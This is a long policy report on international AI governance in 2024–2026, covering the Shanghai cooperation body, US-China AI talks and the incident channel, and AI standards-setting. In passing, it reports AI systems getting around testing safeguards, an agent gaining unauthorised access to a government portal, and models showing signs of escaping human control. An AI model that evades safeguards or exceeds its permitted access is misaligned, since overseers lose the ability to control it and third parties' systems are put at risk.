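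On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. No country had formally announced that it would join before the signing. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty and reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

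China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) says the organisation is to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", guided by the purposes of the UN Charter. China's foreign ministry had presented the proposal as a response to the wishes of the Global South (the world's poorer countries) and as a way to spread AI's benefits. None of the provisions China Daily describes would limit what a developer may build.

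China's position is a little awkward, because it calls the UN the main channel while founding a separate organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. China would presumably answer that the new body supports the UN's work, and Guterres's presence made that easier to argue. But a state that wants influence over the rules gains from having both, and the Shanghai organisation gives China a forum where the United States has no vote.

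### The American case against global governance

Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He later added in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a better future under bureaucracies and central control. The American position is that each country should govern AI on its own, mostly through its existing regulators, and should write new rules only where the old ones don't fit.

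Kratsios used commercial drones as an example in September 2026, when the United States hosted the G20's innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), commercial drones needed new rules because aviation rules were not written for large-scale drone delivery. On this view, aviation regulators understand drones and medical regulators understand diagnosis better than a global AI body would.

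This argument is reasonable for most uses of AI but weaker for frontier models. No particular regulator is responsible for a model that evades its developer's control, and if the model spreads across borders, one country's good rules will not protect it. American officials could reply that a global body would be slow and politicised, and would bind democracies more tightly than their rivals. They may be right, but those objections concern how to design an institution, and the cross-border problem would remain.

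Before the Chapel Hill meeting, a White House official said that the United States would press the G20 not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan called the argument "procedural rather than substantive" because the United States was trying to stop others from creating institutions that could write rules, instead of proposing rules it preferred. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

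The ministers' final statement was milder than the American request. It called on G20 members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over how they govern new technologies, but left them free to take part in international talks. The same sentence appears in *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a shorter document that the ministers adopted at the same meeting. The principles favour existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and reserve new regulation for problems that those rules cannot address. A government that wanted strict limits on frontier models could argue that loss of control is such a problem, and the principles would give others little ground to object.

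That looseness helps explain how everyone could agree. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six topics, including workforce skills, intellectual property and supply chains, and quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on a "historic moment of unity". MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that in the same week China accepted only part of a separate statement by G20 finance ministers, because it objected to language on trade imbalances and debt. Since China was willing to withhold its agreement there, it probably found little in the innovation statement that would harm its interests. The European Union could agree while keeping its AI Act, since the statement accepts risk-based rules that fit national circumstances.

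Lutnick also said that people sometimes stay out of a consensus "to make a point", and his own government had done something similar in Paris.

### The states in between

Norway and Finland published the most demanding text of the year, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders and foreign ministers supported it at its launch on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India were not among them, though the text stayed open for others to endorse.

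The supporters cited recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and breaking into real computer systems. They called on companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also brought back capability thresholds, which had disappeared in Paris, asking UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross those thresholds.

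The call sets ambitious goals but commits its supporters to little. They don't say which government would make the tests mandatory, and UN members need only "explore" the institution. Most of the supporters have no leading frontier developer at home, so they would share in the safety while American and Chinese companies bore most of the delay. This is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but their signatures are weak evidence of whether a state with a lead would accept the same terms.

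Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, blamed the American absence on rivalry. What he hears from Trump, he told Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, is that "the only thing that matters is beating China". This is Støre's impression of Trump's view, from someone campaigning for the opposite policy. It also leaves out that Trump has called warnings of existential danger from AI a "HOAX". A president who doubts the danger has a reason to refuse even if China offers to sign, and one who merely fears China does not. (The dialogue between Trump and Xi is a better place to look for which of these weighs more.)

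Among the countries that Tran describes as hedging between the two powers, Singapore supported the call, but South Korea and India did not, at least at its launch.

Another pledge followed in Paris on 9 November 2026. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The September call had asked for both measures.

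Britain, which stayed off the September list, is seeking a global AI deal through its G20 presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that month that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker", and that he did not want to be a "doom-monger", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. By 30 November his tone had sharpened, and he warned of "a dangerous tipping point" as AI moves towards improving itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

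Burnham wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He set out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026.

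Nobody will oppose AI being a force for good, but the third guardrail, independent checks, may meet resistance because such checks take up developers' time and expose their secrets. Britain chose the G20, which includes both the United States and China; the Norwegian and Finnish text did not have both countries behind it. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country can strike out whatever it dislikes.

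### Do demanding texts lose the leading states?

The record suggests that the more a text requires, the fewer leading AI states sign it. The table below covers the main texts since 2024 and counts only the United States and China as leading states. It omits the Manchester Compact, which has no agreed text to sign.

| Text | What it demands | Participants | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
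| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Work towards thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | Binding duties on human rights, with broad exemptions | 21 signatories, one ratification (October 2026) | Signed, not ratified | Not eligible yet |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Shared priorities, mostly on access and sustainability | About 60 signatories | Refused | Signed |
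| UN panel and dialogue, 2025–26 | Nothing beyond taking part | All UN members | Voted against the panel's membership | Supported |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation, mostly on access and growth | More than 80 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Membership of a new body; no reported limits on models | 29 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
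| G20 innovation statement, September 2026 | National policies that favour innovation | G20 members, by consensus | Agreed | Agreed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Mandatory testing; explore a body able to verify | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Absent | Absent |

The claim holds for the least and most demanding texts. Both powers accepted the New Delhi and G20 texts, which they could follow with almost no change to what they were already doing, and neither supported the call, which was the most demanding.

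How much an agreement demands is a poor guide to whether the United States will support it. The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, though the panel imposes no obligations on states. It declined to sign the Paris summit statement but endorsed the New Delhi one, which was almost as demanding. It also signed the Seoul plan to develop risk thresholds and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is legally binding.

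A change of US government accounts for much of this. Joe Biden was president when the United States signed in Seoul and when it signed the convention, and Donald Trump was president for everything after that. The texts the Trump administration has rejected usually involve an international body or look to it like a step towards regulation, even when they demand little. China has signed texts from the UN, from its own organisation and from summits open to a wide range of countries, but not Western-led ones meant to define dangerous capabilities. Both patterns fit, but with so few cases it's easy to find a rule that fits after the event.

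The direction of cause is also unclear. Demanding texts may drive the leading states away, or organisers who badly want those states to join may write undemanding texts from the start. India and the American hosts of the G20 both had reason to want every state to endorse their texts. The table would look much the same in either case, and only the negotiating drafts could show which clauses were removed and at whose request.

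The same record can't be used to predict how a state would respond to a demanding text that offered something in return, because nobody has yet proposed one. None of these texts gives a reluctant power access to chips, a way to check whether its rival is complying, or a promise that its limits lapse if the rival violates the agreement.

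## What the United States and China have agreed with each other

The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to talk about the risks of AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Nothing they have published commits either of them to limit what its developers build. The talks still matter because an agreement between these two governments could cover most frontier development without any other country joining.

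### From Geneva to New York

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese delegation led by a foreign ministry official in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

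In Peru on 16 November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of the meeting. The United States had dropped the same point from its declaration on military AI a year earlier. The promise required little change from either country, since neither had announced any wish to hand that decision to a machine. It also included no way to verify compliance.

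Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that, two months later, the governments had announced few details. Chow also describes growing worry in both capitals since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led talks in New York on 20 September that were mostly about trade but also covered AI. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that a fragile tariff truce topped the agenda, and Washington was also pressing for supplies of critical minerals. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue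 on AI* (2026).

Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, while the officials who negotiated on AI in New York also negotiate on tariffs. A trade dispute could therefore stall the AI talks. But these officials could also make deals across the two subjects, such as access to chips in exchange for restraint in AI development, which no summit declaration has included.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

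Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the 25th, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both accounts, which are similar enough to compare line by line.

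| Subject | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
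| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese versions have the same substance, and the wording was clearly negotiated. The American version uses "by November" and the Chinese version uses "in November". This difference may just be a matter of drafting, though "by" would also allow an earlier meeting.

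The names differ more noticeably. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese passage uses "AI". Either China did not think it had agreed to the new name or it did not mean to use it at home. The American usage can also mislead, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, whereas the Trump administration means AI in general. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not a negotiation over whether anyone should build superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

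Neither passage defines an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China was more positive and called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

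### Whether the November exchange took place

China expected to work out the details in the November session. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific problems in November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account set out a possible agenda: agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, settle the rules for reporting incidents, and bring more countries into the discussion. Bessent had also said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in November to discuss dangers such as runaway agents (AI systems that act outside their operators' control), according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

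Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", according to the Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The report does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. Five days after the meeting, an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next exchange as planned for November.

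Public sources do not show whether officials held the exchange as a separate meeting or, if they did, what they decided. They may have met quietly, counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or delayed it. By 5 December, the month both governments had named was over, and neither had published an agenda, a definition of an incident or reporting rules.

One result may have come out of Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

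Those are very different promises. If a general orders an attack but leaves a swarm of drones to pick its own targets, the attack satisfies the weaker version but breaks the stronger one. The Chinese account of the meeting contains neither version, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons covered far less, but it is clear what the two presidents affirmed.

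### What a channel for incidents can do

Suppose an AI agent run by a Chinese company malfunctions and starts breaking into the computers of American hospitals. Officials in Washington see an intrusion coming from China and have to decide quickly whether it is a deliberate attack. If Beijing calls to say that a company has lost control of a model and explains how to block it, the American officials have a reason to wait before retaliating.

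The example is plausible. In June 2026, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but the same accident in a Chinese ministry could have looked like espionage.

The channel will be only as useful as the warnings sent through it. A government can't warn of an accident it hasn't heard about, and companies may be slow to report them. Even a government that knows of an accident may hesitate to warn a rival, because it would be admitting fault and revealing what the model can do. A state that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. American officials would have to judge a Chinese warning partly by whether earlier ones had turned out to be true, but China has not sent any yet.

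The governments also have not said publicly how the channel would work in practice. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, and notes that some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Yuyuan Tantian wanted deadlines for reporting and consequences for a side that fails to report, which would make using the channel an obligation but would still only require the two sides to talk.

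A working channel would not stop either country from training a more dangerous model. Abiri argues that notification helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. The channel could even make both countries a little more comfortable racing, by lowering the chance that an accident leads to war. That isn't a good argument against having one, since accidents may well happen anyway.

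### How the two countries compete while they talk

In the same months, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

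Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the American official is right, distillation matters for any future limit, because a leading country that can't keep rivals from copying its models has a smaller lead and so less room to slow down on its own.

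On 15 November, EconoTimes summarised a Financial Times report that the United States and eight partners had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China. The summary, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), gives few details, so it is hard to judge how much the accord requires, but its purpose is clearly to reduce exposure to China. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Trump met Xi on 19 November.

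The pressure continued after Trump returned home. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence. He said China was ordering few of them while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". On 24 November Caixin reported that the United States had put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on its export blacklist.

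The talks may still be sincere despite these measures, since governments often negotiate with rivals they are trying to weaken. American officials could argue that a secure lead would let them act with some caution. China has reason to see it differently, because freezing development now would preserve an American lead that export controls helped to create. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs would strain the détente.

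### A warning in a party journal

In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). On Sheehan's reading, the essay is a significant sign of what the party will now let its own journal say, though it is not policy. An essay on the failings of global governance also supports China's long-standing case for a larger UN role, so its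 authors had a reason to use alarming language whether or not the leadership shares the alarm.

The essay weakens a common American argument that China regards loss of control as a Western worry and would never slow down for it. But only two months earlier, Chinese state media had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Trump had called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Each government suspected that a call for restraint was a trick by the other, and an essay in a Chinese journal is unlikely to change Trump's mind.

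### The start of limits, or rivals managing a crisis

Optimism about the talks rests mainly on what the two sides say they will discuss next. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Yuyuan Tantian's agenda has more potential than it may seem to, because the governments need a shared definition of a severe loss of control to know when to use the channel, and they could later use that definition to decide when a developer must stop. The thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul would have served that purpose, but China did not sign the plan.

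The evidence that the talks are crisis management is stronger, largely because American officials describe them that way. In the same speech, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from common dangers and keep them from misreading each other. He told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, but said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kratsios welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This conflicts with China's wish to bring in more countries.

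Some supporters in Washington value the talks for reasons that have little to do with restraint. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue lets the United States see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and spoke of exploiting those vulnerabilities as well as understanding them. Chinese officials can read such remarks and may be less frank as a result.

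Trump's motive remains unclear. He gave American leadership as his reason for avoiding guardrails, which suggests he fears falling behind. He also dismissed the gravest warnings as a conspiracy, which suggests he doubts the danger. But a channel for serious incidents makes little sense to someone who thinks none will happen. He probably accepts that AI can cause accidents bad enough to start a conflict, but rejects the claim that they justify slowing down. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

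China's willingness is just as untested. Xi's calls for human control commit Chinese developers to nothing specific, and Beijing has not publicly offered to cap its models if Washington does the same. Such an offer would pressure an American government that says it can't slow down because of China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami, where they also have a tariff deal to finish.

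## How technical standards for AI are made and what they can require

American and Chinese delegates were writing AI standards together while officials from the two countries were still arranging to discuss what counts as an AI incident. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the committee that oversees international computing standards, listed China, Russia and the United States among the participating members for its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo. Rival states have cooperated on AI standards for years, but mostly where they give up little by doing so.

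### Who writes them

Two federations of national standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Its parent committee, JTC 1, created it at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, according to the *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). The American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat, according to ISO. SC 42 works on shared terminology, data, AI applications and the trustworthiness of AI systems.

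CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, set up a committee called JTC 21 in 2021. It writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. According to the International Telecommunication Union's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the committee has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries.

The ITU also writes standards, mostly for telecommunications. It is a UN agency whose members are governments, so states have a more direct voice there than in ISO. The IEEE is a professional association of engineers in which individuals and companies take part instead of countries. One IEEE standard describes how designers should address ethical concerns while building a system.

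The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (find the risks), measure, and manage. NIST does not certify companies that use the framework.

### One standard, from proposal to certificate

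SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, published in December 2023.

Under ISO's rules, a standard begins as a proposal, which needs support from national standards bodies and a promise from several of them to supply experts. A working group writes drafts and the committee comments on them. National bodies then vote on the resulting draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

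In ISO, each country has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as China's, and no country has a veto. In the G20, either the United States or China can strike out a sentence it dislikes. Both can accept having no veto in ISO because no country has to use ISO's standards.

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and choose how to deal with them. It must also audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The organisation decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

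Private auditors, not ISO, issue certificates. A company hires an auditor to examine its documents and then how it works in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate from Schellman, an American audit firm. The certificate means the auditors found that Anthropic's management system met the standard. They did not test its models for dangerous abilities, so the certificate does not establish that any of them is safe. In principle, a developer could decide that a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious accident was acceptable, record that decision properly and keep its certificate. The records still have some value, because it is easier to hold a company to account for ignoring a warning if they show who was supposed to act on it.

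### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A standard gains legal force when a law refers to it. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered companies a defence in court if they followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

The European Union has a more developed method, which it has used for product safety since 1985. The law sets out essential requirements and leaves the technical details to standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write these standards, then reviews the result. If satisfied, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. This gives it a legal effect the Commission calls a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply another way, but it must then show that its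 method is good enough, so most will probably use the standard.

The first standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

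The European Commission considered adopting an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which could have saved time. It ruled the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's article on quality management because the two define "risk" in fundamentally different ways. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In the AI Act, it is the probability and severity of harm. For example, a recruitment tool that quietly rejects older applicants may do a lot of harm while posing little threat to its maker's objectives.

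WTO members have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. In 2002, Peru won a WTO case against the EU under this commitment. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species, although an international food standard allowed other species, including one that Peru exported, to carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines".

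If a regulation pursues a legitimate aim and follows the relevant international standard, the WTO presumes that it does not obstruct trade unnecessarily. So a country with few AI specialists has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to copy SC 42's work. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as unsuitable. WTO rules probably allow this, but nobody has tested it in a dispute, and lawyers could argue about whether rules on how a company manages itself count as product regulations.

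### Why the European standards are late

The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, before the Act was law, and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 more than fourteen months after that date, and it covers only one of the ten subjects in the request.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre warned in 2024 that the committee was struggling to agree even on which standards to write and what they should cover. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, also blames the complexity of the work, the tight timetable and the standards bodies' limited resources. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

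In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft with enough support in its public consultation could skip the final formal vote, a measure they called exceptional and temporary (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee would deal with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but it means companies follow the first edition before the committee has dealt with sound objections to it.

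The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems partly because of this delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years is still very long for AI, given that OpenAI released ChatGPT only four years ago.

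International work was almost as slow at first. In December 2020, three years after SC 42 was founded, ISO listed six published standards from the committee and 22 in development.

### Why rivals agree on standards and not on limits

Suppose an American and a Chinese company each have a format for labelling AI-generated images. If both use the same format, each gains 10 because their products can read each other's labels, but the company that gives up its own format loses 3 on redesign. If they use different formats, neither gains anything. Once they settle on the American format, the Chinese company is 7 better off than with no agreement and would lose all of that by leaving, so nobody needs to police the agreement.

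Now suppose the standard is a safety test that costs each of two companies 5, and each company that runs it makes AI safer by an amount worth 4 to each of them. If both run the test, each ends up 3 ahead (4 plus 4, minus 5). But if only one runs it, the company that skips it ends up 4 ahead and the one that runs it loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one over the fishing quota, and a committee vote cannot solve it.

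Real standards lie somewhere between these two examples. The placing of each in the table is a judgement.

| Standard | What it requires | Why follow it | What a company gains by skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42's shared terminology | Using AI terms in the same sense | Contracts and laws are easier to write | Almost nothing |
| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for managing risks, with the organisation setting its own limits | Customers and insurers may ask for it | Staff time and, for a certificate, audit fees |
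| EN 18286 | A management system designed around the AI Act | It is the easiest way to satisfy EU law | More, but the company must then prove compliance some other way |
| A limit on frontier models (hypothetical) | Holding back a model that passes a danger threshold | Everyone is safer | Possibly the lead in AI |

None of the existing standards in the table is close to the last row. EN 18286 is further along than the others because the law behind it, rather than the standard itself, gives authorities the power to punish companies.

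EN 18286 belongs to the part of the AI Act on high-risk systems, which covers uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. It was not written for the dangers that worried governments at Bletchley Park. General-purpose models have separate rules, and the European Commission has endorsed a code of practice for them, according to its *General FAQ*.

The labelling example also helps explain why the United States and China fight over standards while still writing them together. Both want a common format, but each would prefer its own. After Washington put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its export blacklist in 2019, American companies held back in standards meetings that Huawei attended, for fear of breaking the law. The Commerce Department concluded that their silence was giving influence to China, and in June 2020 it changed its rules so that they could share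 technology with Huawei for standards work.

Chinese companies have not always succeeded either. In 2019, Huawei and its partners proposed a redesign of the internet's basic protocol at the ITU, but Western governments and engineers successfully opposed it. In Europe, the Commission left ETSI, a third European standards body, out of its request for AI standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the Commission did so because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

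### Whether companies control the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory's main complaint is about who takes part in JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, so the group searched online and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Only 13 came from civil society. More than half of the company representatives were from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones, including four current employees of Microsoft and four of IBM. The group found four people from Chinese companies, all from Huawei.

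A multinational can join the national delegation of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries supported each other and then turned out to "have the same line manager". If this is common, the usual safeguard of consulting many countries is weaker than it looks.

The Commission's reply is partly persuasive. The Commission argues that writing technical rules requires people who build the technology, and that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would exclude every AI company from the drafting. Small businesses also have more influence than one would expect from the head count, because their representative body leads the working group that produced the quality management standard.

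The Commission has been less consistent about how many of the experts come from industry. It told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. Later it told the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a March 2025 questionnaire. Neither the campaigners' own count nor the questionnaire is reliable. The campaigners counted only people who advertise their role online, fewer than half of the 300-plus experts in the ITU's count, and the questionnaire covered only those who answered it. The committee could settle the matter by publishing a list of its experts.

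It has chosen not to, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else was there. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission described transparency as a key principle for standards bodies and one of the WTO's principles for their work, but it later admitted that it did not know which organisations the experts worked for. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), asked the Commission for more openness.

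Critics also object that standards regulate process rather than results. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, conceded that this focus "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, warned that a company could complete every required step for detecting bias and still sell a biased system. The Commission checks drafts for reproducible tests and for requirements on the product itself, but the first standard to pass was about management.

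An engineer can specify how to measure the difference between an AI system's error rates for men and women, but how large a difference the law should tolerate is a political choice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that neither the AI Act nor its standards were likely to answer such questions. Similarly, a standards committee could define a test of how dangerous a frontier model is, but governments would have to decide which score is too high.

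### Governments testing models together

Several governments have tried to develop the tests themselves. After the Bletchley summit, they set up AI safety institutes, and in 2024 they joined these into a network, which does not include China. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

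In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year, and a neutral name probably made it easier to keep the United States in the network.

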